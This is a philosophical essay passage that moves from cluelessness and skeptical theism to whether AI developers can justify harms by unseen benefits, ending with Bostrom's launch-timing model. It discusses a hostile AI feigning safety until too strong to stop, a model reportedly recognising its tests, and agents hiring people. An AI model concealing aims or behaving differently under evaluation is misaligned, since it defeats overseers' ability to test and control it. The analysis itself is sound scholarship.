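Howard-Snyder uses a similar distinction to turn the moral-practice objection into a dilemma. Some moral theories make rightness depend on facts that are mostly hidden from us. Objective consequentialism, for example, permits an act only if its total consequences, to the end of time, are no worse than those of any alternative. Nobody knows the total consequences of helping, so people who accept this theory should already doubt whether the woman ought to help, and should reject premise 4 whatever they think of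 skeptical theism. Other theories make rightness depend on something the agent can find out, such as her own beliefs. One of Howard-Snyder's rules is that we should prevent horrific evil when we can, unless we believe there is better reason not to. The woman has no such belief, so she ought to help, whether or not unseen goods exist. People who accept this rule should reject premise 3.

Non-consequentialist theories can also make moral judgements depend on hidden facts. W. D. Ross thought that we have several basic duties, including a duty to benefit others and a duty not to injure them. Someone who buries a landmine injures the child who treads on it fifty years later, so whether an act is an injury can depend on the distant future. Howard-Snyder reports that Ross moved closer to a belief-based theory during the 1930s because he disliked the doubts his earlier theory produced.

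The belief-based half of the dilemma is less secure than Howard-Snyder suggests. He also offers a belief-based consequentialism, which permits an act as long as the agent does not believe that its total consequences are worse than those of some alternative. He thinks this theory requires us to intervene. But if the woman is unsure about the total consequences, she doesn't believe that walking on is worse, so the theory permits her to walk on and leaves her with no duty to help. The rule about preventing horrific evil avoids this result because it makes helping the default. That default is sensible, but it comes from our moral convictions about suffering, not from the distinction between fact and belief.

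Belief-based rules also excuse a fanatic who sincerely thinks that the boy's death would serve a greater good. An evidence-based rule would condemn him, since he has no evidence for this. But to apply that rule, we need to know what the evidence supports when nobody can put a probability on unseen goods, which was the original problem. The other half of the dilemma doesn't solve it either. Even if everyone who cares about total consequences faces the same ignorance as skeptical theists, nobody has yet explained how the woman knows what to do.

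### Lenman's bandit

This wider ignorance, called *cluelessness*, means having no usable evidence about which of two acts has the better long-run consequences. James Lenman argued in 2000 that it makes consequentialism unworkable. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), many acts affect which people will come to exist and so have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, which makes the consequences we can foresee a tiny part of the total. Saving the boy is clearly such an act, because he may have children and grandchildren.

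Lenman's best-known example, which Howard-Snyder retells, is a bandit named Richard who raids a village in southern Germany in the first century and spares a pregnant woman. A hundred or so generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Richard has no idea that this will happen. Neither do the people who later introduce two of Hitler's ancestors to each other, though they also contribute to his birth.

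The effects of an act are unlikely to fade like ripples on a pond, though some consequentialists used to say they do. Greaves explains why in *Cluelessness* (2016). If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she slightly delays both of them and everybody they later meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a result of her stopping, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

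We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to balance out in fact. Suppose a man tosses a coin before each step and walks one metre east for heads and one metre west for tails. Many of his steps cancel, but his average distance from the start still grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 metres after 100 steps to about 80 metres after 10,000. In the same way, the unforeseen effects of the woman's choice will almost certainly add up to much more than one boy's life, for better or worse. Greaves therefore accepts that, for acts like these, we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident about which will turn out better.

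### When unknown effects cancel

Greaves denies that this matters for the choice itself. For each way we can imagine that helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact counterpart, just as plausible, in which failing to help her does. If we give each story and its counterpart the same probability, they make no difference to the comparison between the two acts. Suppose the dictator would kill a million people, and the chance of producing him is one in a billion whether or not we help. Both acts then add 0.001 expected deaths from this source. The actual effects will almost certainly not cancel, but the expected effects do, so we can choose by comparing the foreseeable effects alone.

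This point also weakens premise 3 of the moral-practice objection. The earlier calculation counted only the unseen goods that the woman might destroy by helping. Let *r* be the probability that she would destroy an equally large unseen good by walking on. The expected value of helping is now 1 − 100*q* + 100*r*, which is 1 if *q* equals *r*. It is still 1 if she has no idea how large *q* is, as long as she has no more reason to expect an unseen good on one side than on the other. So to reach a verdict, she needs to judge only that unseen goods are no likelier to favour walking on than helping, not that they are unlikely.

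That judgement relies on some form of the principle of indifference, on which we should give possibilities equal probabilities when our evidence favours none of them. The principle has a bad reputation, and Howard-Snyder illustrates the problem with a factory that makes square tiles with sides anywhere between 0 and 10 centimetres long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next tile has sides of 5 centimetres or less is one half. If all areas from 0 to 100 square centimetres are equally likely, the chance that its area is 25 square centimetres or less is one quarter. But these two conditions describe the same tiles, so the principle gives two different probabilities for the same event. He concludes that a person with no evidence should give a vague probability, even the whole range from 0 to 1, or none at all.

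Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only an unrestricted principle. If we know only that someone is about to toss a coin, we should give heads a probability of one half, and medical statistics rely on similar neutral starting points. Someone who rejected all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result. The woman's choice is also less troublesome than the tiles, because she only has to notice that each story about helping has a mirror image about walking on, and doesn't have to choose between two ways of dividing up a range.

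Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) is more pessimistic about the principle but supports Greaves on this point. Mason argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality as a whole. On this view, we would also lose practical rationality if we followed Howard-Snyder's suggestion that we might assign no probabilities at all. Dale Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in one.

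Howard-Snyder also has a more practical objection. To work out an expected value, the woman would have to list every act open to her and every possible outcome of each, then assign each outcome a value and a probability. The boy would die long before she finished. Greaves answers that she needs only the difference in expected value between two acts, so she can leave out whatever is the same for both. She may not need to calculate even that. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a more recent defence of utilitarianism, points out that people may promote expected value best by following rules of thumb. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) makes a statistical case for such rules, arguing that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we can't trace the results of each act.

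### When they do not cancel

Greaves thinks that other choices involve a more serious kind of cluelessness, in which we have some reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one act, some reason to expect them to favour the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the young lives saved, but saving those lives also changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children people choose to have. Some people argue that the world has too many inhabitants and others that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to suppose that they exactly balance. Greaves also takes from Emily Clough the worry that foreign money for health care might make citizens less inclined to demand care from their own governments.

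It is hard to say whether the roadside rescue is a simple or a complex case of cluelessness. Unlike helping an old lady across the road, saving a child's life has an obvious systematic effect on the population. One rescue affects the population far less than a national bednet programme does, but it also saves far fewer lives, so the balance between the two effects might be much the same. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The rescue suggests at least that the border between the two kinds of case is unclear.

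If the unforeseen effects don't cancel, it is hard to say what the woman may do. Suppose she can't choose between two sets of probabilities. Helping is better than walking on by 1 on one set, and worse by 3 on the other. Greaves considers a liberal rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative is better on every set. It permits the woman either to help or to walk on. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any set, so it forbids both. Greaves tentatively prefers a rule that leaves it indeterminate whether each act is permissible, because this best explains why such choices make people uncomfortable. None of these rules implies that the woman ought to help.

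Greaves herself is unsure how serious the problem is. Choosing a job, having a child and giving up caffeine all involve reasons that we can't weigh precisely, and she thinks that someone who was paralysed by every such choice would be close to mentally ill. People may worry too much about the unforeseen effects of charity, or their discomfort may have some other source.

Another response starts from the rescue case, where we are more certain that the woman ought to help the boy than we are of any theory about the long-run value of population growth. This gives us reason to doubt any theory that makes her duty depend on that value. The boy's need gives her a reason to help him regardless of the effect on the world's total. A theory that includes this reason can still give weight to consequences without requiring her to settle a debate about overpopulation before she helps. It also explains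 why helping should be the default, an assumption the belief-based replies left unexplained.

### Can unseen goods count in favour of an act?

Suppose the woman walks on and defends herself by saying that the boy's suffering may serve some good that nobody can see. If she decides on the reasons available to her, as Bergmann and Rea recommend, she can't count this good. If she counts unseen goods anyway, she must also count those that walking on would prevent, and she has no reason to think that these are smaller or less likely. If she says that nobody can compare the two, then unseen goods don't support either act. At most she could say, with Almeida and Oppy, that her choice was no better than a coin toss, which falls far short of justifying it.

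So the best reply to the moral-practice objection also limits appeals to unseen goods. The woman can know that she ought to help, even if she can't rule out an unseen good that counts against helping, but only because she bases her decision on the reasons she has. Someone who reasons this way can't then use unavailable reasons to justify an act that the available ones count against. Likewise, a motorist who had knocked the boy down could not excuse himself by saying that the injury might lead to something wonderful, since not injuring him might have led to something just as wonderful.

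The woman need not fully understand a reason for it to be available to her. Suppose she telephones a doctor, who tells her not to move the boy even though he is begging her to help him up. She may have no idea what good leaving him there does, and he may suffer more because of it. But she has evidence that it does some good, because doctors know about injuries and this one has no motive to mislead her. If she learned that the person on the phone knew no medicine, or would profit from the boy's death, she would lose that evidence and have to rely on what she could see for herself.

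## Can an AI developer use the defence that theists offer for God?

God would be the extreme case of an adviser like the doctor on the telephone, since he would know everything and want only what is good. An AI developer that asks the public to accept harm for benefits nobody can see needs at least some of the same knowledge and good intentions.

Several writers have compared AI with God, though none makes quite this comparison. John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares skeptical theists with people who warn of an AI catastrophe. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025), in the journal *Religious Studies*, treats God and a sufficiently advanced AI as two intelligences that are alien to us. *Creatures and creators* (2025), in the same journal, considers how building a superhuman AI would change debates about God's status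 as creator. Good Faith Media's *gods of the Gaps* comes closest to the developer's case. It objects that people justify their actions by appealing to what they take to be divine mystery, and that the pursuit of AI that can beat humans accepts casualties for the sake of an ultimate good. None of these writers checks a company against the attributes that theists ascribe to God, or separates the different claims that a company might make. The two steps below extend their work, and these writers may not agree with the result.

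### What the defence assumes of God

An *inscrutability argument* is the claim that unseen goods may justify a harm, so our failure to see them doesn't show that the harm is unjustified. Skeptical theists can use one because they suppose that God knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good. If such a being lets a fawn burn, he must have a sufficient reason, and the only question is whether we should expect to see it. Supposing that a company exists doesn't guarantee that there is a sufficient reason for the harms it causes.

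According to Bergmann's theses, we may be ignorant of evils as well as goods. This need not trouble a theist, because an all-knowing God would have taken the hidden evils into account before permitting anything. A company can't take into account harms it doesn't know about, so when it appeals to the limits of human knowledge, it also weakens its own judgement that the good will exceed the bad.

A perfectly good God would never permit an evil without a sufficient reason, so if he permits one, there must be such a reason. A company with shareholders might release a product whether or not the good outweighs the harm, so its decision is weaker evidence. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the good of a planned release outweighs the harm. The company would go ahead in 95 per cent of cases where the good outweighs the harm, and in 80 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Its decision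 to release then raises the probability only to about 54 per cent. If the company would go ahead in just 10 per cent of the bad cases, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. So a financial interest doesn't show that a company is wrong, and a company that has often given up profitable releases for safety deserves more trust than one that never has.

God's unlimited power makes him harder to defend than a company. A company, like a surgeon, can argue that some harms are unavoidable side effects of a good, but it still has to compare the release with a later or more restricted one.

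One part of the theist's defence suits a developer quite well. As with the stranded motorist, the good may come from *permitting* a possible evil rather than from the evil itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent doesn't force a child to do her homework, in the hope that she will become responsible, which she can do only if she is free to fail. Altman's appeal to "people having the agency" has this form. He can argue that people can't have powerful tools without the freedom to misuse them, without claiming that a scam does any good. This argument doesn't depend on hidden goods, because we already have some idea what that freedom is worth. But the child who risks a bad mark is the one who may become more responsible, whereas someone who loses his savings to a scam may never have used the tool.

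Some theists also believe God has special rights over his creatures because he made them. Even if making something gives the maker rights over it, an AI developer has no such rights over the people its system might harm, because it did not make them.

### "We know the benefits but cannot show you"

A company might say that it has evidence it can't publish, perhaps because the details would help competitors or people who want to build weapons. The public would then have to take its word. That isn't wrong in itself, since people learn most of what they know from others, but they can lose their reasons to trust a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employee who accepts his boss's explanation of a new policy, then remembers how often the boss has misled him about such policies.

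In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) applies a similar thought to God. The world contains a vast number of evils that nobody can explain. Wielenberg thinks that, if God exists, the best explanation is that we understand very little about why God does anything, a view he calls opaque theism. Similarly, an infant may grasp that her parent wants her to be healthy and still have no idea why the parent takes her for a painful vaccination. Wielenberg adds that, in Christian scripture, God has sometimes deceived people about the future. In Matthew's Gospel, for instance, Jesus tells his disciples that their generation will not pass away before the end of the age. Wielenberg concludes that God's statements about the future can't give us knowledge. The promise of eternal life, for example, may be true, but God's word gives us no reason to believe it.

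Many Christians would reject his reading of Matthew. Some hold that the events have already happened, and others that Jesus didn't mean the disciples' own lifetimes. But the form of the argument doesn't depend on the Bible. Wielenberg thinks that hidden reasons and a record of deception undermine trust more together than either does alone. If we could see a deceptive speaker's reasons, we could often tell which statements to distrust, and if a speaker with hidden reasons had never misled anyone, we could rely on that record.

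The same applies to a company's word about future benefits. A company's record can count against it even if it has never lied, because honest mistakes also make a forecaster unreliable. Knowing that the company wants to cure disease doesn't help much either, just as an infant who knows that her parent wants her to be healthy still can't tell whether a particular injection is a good idea. Unlike Wielenberg's God, though, a company can easily address the problem, either by publishing dated forecasts that people can check or by disclosing its reasons. If the public can't safely see the evidence, independent reviewers could examine it in confidence, and their report would put the public in roughly the position of the woman with the doctor on the telephone. If a company refuses even this, its word gives us little additional reason to believe in the benefits.

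### "We do not know them, but we expect them"

Altman's published remarks are mostly of this kind. He expects people to do far more good than bad with AI, but he doesn't claim to have a cure that he is keeping secret.

A forecast can be a good reason to act, but skeptical theism doesn't support it. If we understand future goods so poorly that finding no evidence of a benefit is no reason to doubt it, we also understand them too poorly to expect it. A theist avoids this problem because her expectation comes from her belief in God, so she doesn't need to know how the suffering leads to the good. A company's expectation has to come from evidence about AI, medicine and the rest of the world, and critics are entitled to examine that evidence and find it weak.

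*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the extreme view that we should make known problems such as climate change worse for now in order to build a superintelligence that will then solve them. It concludes that we don't have sufficient reason to think such a system is close enough to justify substantial risks. For the plan to work, developers must be able to build the system, they must build it before the extra damage becomes irreversible, the system must be able to solve the problem, and governments must then act on its solution. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole plan has about a 41 per cent chance of working. With climate change, the last step may well be the least likely, because governments already have plenty of good advice that they don't follow.

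One advantage of forecasts over appeals to hidden goods is that they can be proved wrong. If a developer predicts that by a certain year AI will halve the time it takes to bring a cancer drug to patients, everyone can check whether it has. A forecast that AI will do "more good than bad", with no date or measure, is almost as hard to refute as a claim about God's hidden purposes.

### "The AI will find them"

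A developer can also admit that it doesn't know what the benefits will be and leave the question to a future machine. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport criticises AI companies for claiming that their models will program their own, far more capable successors. He calls the idea a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid the technical details. He also claims that nobody has any idea how to build such machines, but his objection doesn't depend on this. Even if they are possible, each appeal to a future machine replaces a step that outsiders could have checked with one they can't.

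*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* argues that any AI able to overcome the human limits on which skeptical theists rely would probably be as opaque to us as the world it was meant to explain. Suppose a future system reported that the fawn's five days of pain had prevented something worse. If we couldn't follow its reasoning, we would again have to accept the claim on trust.

We would be in the same position if a system announced that an earlier release had been worth the harm. But this problem doesn't affect every benefit, because people can often check an answer without understanding how anyone found it. Few people can see at a glance which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, doctors could run a trial of a cancer drug even if nobody understood how an AI had designed it. So a future AI's opacity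 matters much more when it judges what is good overall than when it designs drugs. But doctors can't run the trial until the drug exists, so the trial doesn't help a developer who has to justify a release now.

The article ends by suggesting that even an explanation of evil might not be enough, because people would need a "relational understanding" of why God permitted it. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI release may want to know why the people in charge thought the risk acceptable. A later finding by a machine that things turned out well can't explain that decision, because it wasn't their reason.

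Deferring to a future AI also assumes that it would choose what is good. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick replies to a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, who said that AI would achieve what many religions expect of their deities. Kaebnick uses Plato's Euthyphro dilemma, which asks whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject the question because they think that God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick points out that AI and goodness are plainly separate. Nothing would become good just because an AI chose it, and we can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad. If the founder meant only that nobody can stop AI, Kaebnick remarks, the best response might be to "run for the hills". To celebrate its arrival, we need an independent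 reason to think that what it does will be good.

A defender could reply that a very intelligent AI would be good at recognising what is good, even though its choices don't make anything good. Danaher has some sympathy for this view because he thinks that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. He may be right, but many intelligent people behave badly. We would also need a way to tell whether the system had found a moral truth or only an argument that we weren't intelligent enough to refute.

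### Foreseeing the benefits but not the harms

A developer that claims to foresee benefits may say, when harm occurs, that nobody could have foreseen it. This plea has some basis. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine acts in ways that its manufacturer could not predict, so that it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer and there is nobody else to blame. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which pursue goals with little human supervision. An agent's behaviour depends on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tools it uses and the other agents it meets, so no single person fully controls it.

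The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a developer might foresee benefits in general but miss a particular harm, just as a fire chief can predict that there will be house fires this winter without knowing which houses will burn. But a developer can also foresee harms in general, as Altman does when he says that bad things "are going to happen". A developer is inconsistent if it takes credit for benefits in general, without having to name a disease or a drug, but accepts blame only for harms that somebody predicted in detail.

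A developer might defend this difference by saying that it trains a system to be useful, whereas harms come mostly from misuse and malfunction. People can often predict the results they aim for better than those they try to avoid. This defence is reasonable if the company trains for the promised benefit, such as writing code. It is less convincing if the benefit is a cure that nobody yet knows how to find, because a system unpredictable enough to surprise its makers with a new drug could also cause harm in ways they didn't foresee.

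Krook would hold developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the company intended the harm. This would make the argument about foresight less important. There is some fairness in this, because a company keeps the revenue when customers find a profitable use that it did not foresee.

### Do warnings about AI have the same weakness?

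The developer's critics also appeal to things nobody can see. Danaher's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that AI could cause human extinction. His premises are that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that whatever that goal is, the system would probably have reasons to acquire resources, including ones that humans need to live.

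An obvious reply is to test the system in a closed environment and release it only after it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answers that a hostile system might recognise the test and behave well until it had grown too strong for anyone to stop, which he calls the treacherous turn. Danaher sees the same pattern in the debate about evil. Rowe infers that some suffering is pointless because it seems pointless, and the testers infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe. Wykstra and Bostrom both object that a far superior mind may have purposes we can't detect.

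The calculation about the fawn applies here too. If a hostile system would pass the test 95 per cent of the time, a pass is very weak evidence of safety, and further tests hardly help if a system that can cheat on one test can cheat on them all. But passing never makes hostility more likely. The possibility of a treacherous turn can therefore justify keeping a suspicion after a pass, but Bostrom needs his three premises to justify having it in the first place, just as a theist needs independent reasons to believe in God.

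Danaher thinks the comparison could support either of two conclusions. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd. If good behaviour is never evidence of safety, then in 2015 we should have worried that Google's self-driving car or IBM's question-answering system Watson was already pretending to be safe. That would be like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises prove nothing. The other is that Bostrom's reasoning is right and we should be far more alarmed than he is, to the point of shutting down existing AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but he thinks one difference between God and AI favours alarm. If God made everything, then everything we observe is some evidence of his intentions, whereas a few tests in an artificial setting are much weaker evidence of a machine's.

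A developer can use Danaher's comparison against its critics by arguing that if they won't accept a promised cure that nobody can test for, nobody should accept a predicted takeover that can't be tested for either. Such fears have already influenced governments. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* includes the complaint that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems", with the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act among its examples. The developer's argument is fair against anyone who relies on the treacherous turn alone, because a warning that no possible observation could weaken deserves no more credit than a promise that none could refute.

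### Which hopes and fears can we assess now?

In 2025, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposed testing both hopes and fears about AI by asking whether the possible future in question lies within the "technological horizon". The horizon covers the futures we can reasonably understand from what we now know about AI systems and the society that will use them. Within it, Lazar supposes that today's systems improve in some plausible way and asks what dangers and opportunities would follow, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, if AI agents become reliable while a few large platform companies still dominate the online economy, the agents will tend to concentrate power further. We can assess that claim today by studying the agents and the companies.

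Lazar's approach casts doubt on some arguments from each side. He criticises the view that superintelligence will kill everyone regardless of the world it enters, because that view ignores everything we know about the world. He also doubts that anyone can say what unlimited scientific progress would bring, and compares it to predicting the result of asking a genie for infinite wishes. But he suspects that even AI that transforms society lies within the horizon, because today's leading companies will probably build it along much the same lines as their current models. He grants that experts disagree about this, so people who accept his test may still argue about which claims pass it.

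Some fears have become easier to test since Danaher wrote. In 2015 an AI that behaved differently when watched was largely a thought experiment. The idea is less remote now that Rodriguez has reported that GPT-6 Astra often recognised it was being tested. This doesn't show that Astra has hidden aims, but it means testers can look for one of the abilities a treacherous turn would require. That ability also affects how much we can learn from good behaviour. A hostile system that recognised each test half the time, independently of the others, and misbehaved whenever it didn't would have about one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests. A more cautious system might behave well whenever it was in doubt, so the real figure could be much higher, but testers can also investigate whether a system does this.

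Krook describes a similar change. Earlier researchers assumed that AI agents couldn't carry out physical tasks without advanced robots. RentAHuman, a platform created in 2025, lets agents hire people to do them. In February 2026, one agent advertised for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to a club door in Barcelona. Krook concedes that the platform is opaque and that some users call it a scam. Still, anyone who fears that agents will recruit people for crimes can now point to a working prototype that lets agents hire people, though it doesn't show them hiring anyone for a crime.

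A critic who warns that an AI might be clever enough to pass every safety test while hiding its aims has no better evidence than a developer who promises a cure nobody can describe. But this doesn't make the developer's promise any more credible. Danaher points out that if an AI might be hiding its aims, we may be unable to tell whether its apparent benefits are real in the long run. A patient cured by an AI's drug knows that the drug helped her, but she can't conclude that the system will do more good than harm, because a hostile system might also cure people while it was still weak. A developer can avoid this doubt by insisting that good behaviour in tests is evidence of safety, but then it can hardly object when critics ask for tests of the benefits too.

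## Can a large enough hoped-for benefit make up for its uncertainty?

A developer can admit that a benefit is uncertain and still argue that it is worth a large risk because it would be so great. Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2014 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction, has since worked out this argument in detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she runs a small risk of death every day, and those risks add up. If the operation works, she gains many years in better health.

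On this view, people are still in danger if they refuse a dangerous technology. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within several decades if nothing changes. Superintelligence might kill them sooner, but it might also cure their diseases and stop them ageing.

Bostrom's calculation includes only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He leaves future generations to later work and sets aside more exotic possibilities, such as that we live in a computer simulation.

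### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent. Someone who faces the same risk every year lives, on average, for 1 divided by that risk, which here is about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

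(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁ / (*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the annual risk of death without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the annual risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), while *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If the quality stays the same, they cancel and the threshold is again 97 per cent. If life becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to almost 99 per cent.

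The result depends much more on how long people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, *m*₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would be 33 per cent. Even that may sound far too high, since few people would accept a one-in-three chance of dying today to gain twenty more years of life.

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and later versions of his model count each extra year for less than the one before. At the middle value he takes from health economics for this decline, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. But this lowers the 97 per cent threshold only to about 93 per cent. The studies behind the health-economics value concern lives of ordinary length, so applying it to a life of 1,400 years is an extrapolation.

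### What if the life extension never arrives?

In the simple model, everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. But superintelligence might do no harm and still fail to stop ageing, or the treatments might come too late for most people now alive. A heart surgeon can tell a patient how earlier patients fared after the same operation, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

Bostrom doesn't put a probability on this kind of failure, but his model is easy to extend. Let *p* be the probability that the life extension arrives if there is no catastrophe, and suppose that life expectancy otherwise stays at 40. A launch without a catastrophe is then worth 40 + 1,360*p* years on average, and launching raises life expectancy only if

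*x* < 1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360*p*)

The table gives this threshold for several values of *p*. The last column also applies a 3 per cent annual discount, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in his paper for people who care less about years further in the future.

| *p*: chance that the life extension arrives | Highest risk of catastrophe, no discount | Highest risk, 3 per cent discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 44% |
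| 0.5 | 94% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.08% |

A large benefit can make up for a good deal of uncertainty. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,400 years would still justify a 25 per cent risk. But the result depends on *p*, which the calculation can't establish. An optimist who sets *p* at 0.1 and a sceptic who sets it at 0.001 can agree on all of the arithmetic and still disagree more than twentyfold about the risk worth taking, and nobody has evidence that would settle which of them is right.

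A defender could plausibly argue that *p* must be high if the system being launched really is superintelligent, because it would then be much better than people at medical research. A company releasing a somewhat better model can't use the same figure, because its *p* is the chance that this model, rather than a later or safer one, brings about the life extension.

Medicine may also make progress without superintelligence. If it has a 5 per cent chance of producing the same life extension, the expected value of not launching rises from 40 to 108 years. With *p* at 0.1 and no discount, the threshold then falls from 77 to 39 per cent. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could make a much later launch best.

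### How long is it worth waiting?

Few people propose never building superintelligence at all, so Bostrom also asks when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In his model, safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by the same fraction every year. If *r* is the continuous rate that corresponds to this fraction, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

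(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already below this level, it is best to launch at once. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and that safety work lowers it by about 10 per cent a year. At first, another year of work removes about five percentage points of risk. It also costs the lives of about 2.5 per cent of people, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 19 per cent, another year removes only about two points, which is roughly what the deaths during that year cost. Bostrom's formula gives these waits for a risk that starts at 50 per cent:

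| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waits are longest when progress is moderately slow. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths.

These figures again assume that the life extension is certain. People have less reason to hurry if it probably won't happen. If *p* is only 0.01, the best wait in the 10 per cent case grows from 9 years to about 22, and the risk at launch falls to 5 per cent.

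Discounting the future usually favours waiting too. At 3 per cent a year, the wait in the same case rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because distant centuries count for less while the danger of dying in the launch comes soon. Bostrom finds that this effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, since someone who discounts the future also dislikes waiting for the better life to start. If life would be twice as good, a 3 per cent discount shortens the wait from about 9 years to about 7.

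In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety research will go fastest after the system is built but before it is released, when researchers can study the real thing. He therefore recommends building the system quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer who cites him to support a quick release leaves out the second half of this advice, because he thinks a pause does the most good just before release.

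He also models safety tests and finds that basing the release date on test results is better than fixing it in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a test goes badly. By Rodriguez's account, OpenAI did not wait when its testers couldn't vouch for GPT-6 Astra.

Bostrom doesn't support every pause. A badly designed one might drive research underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. A pause also tends to be worse for the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a better one. Their own interests therefore generally favour an earlier launch than the interests of the young and well-off do.

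### Whose future does the calculation leave out?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on counting only people now alive. In Bostrom's model, the only loss from a launch that ends humanity is the 40 or so years each person had left. Häggström cares about future generations, as Bostrom did in much of his earlier work, but the model leaves them out.

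Counting the value people place on humanity's survival could change the result a great deal. Suppose people value that survival as much as 400 extra years of their own lives, and expect humanity to survive if nobody launches. With *p* at 0.1, the threshold falls from 77 per cent to 24 per cent. People may not care this much, since most governments spend far more on today's citizens than on the distant future. But someone can give future people modest weight and still think it would be a terrible loss if none ever lived.

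Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures people's welfare and ignores most of what they want. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He cites no survey, and he may underestimate how much people would give to stay alive. Bostrom reports a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows how highly old people can value their time, but not that they would risk that time, and everyone else's, for the chance of much more.

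People also care about their families, but Bostrom replies that these concerns may roughly cancel out, because the old want more time for their grandchildren while the young want treatments for their grandparents. His reply covers concern for living relatives, but the wish for the world to carry on doesn't cancel in the same way. Häggström adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and the lack of it is a separate objection to imposing the risk at all.

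Bostrom says he never offered 97 per cent as an acceptable risk, though some critics treat it as his recommendation. His simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out important factors, including how the gains and losses are distributed. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

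Häggström had expected such an answer. He calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while readers remember them. The charge is too harsh, because the restriction is in the paper's subtitle and philosophers often work out what follows from one view at a time. But Bostrom ends with hedged practical advice that rests on the same restriction.

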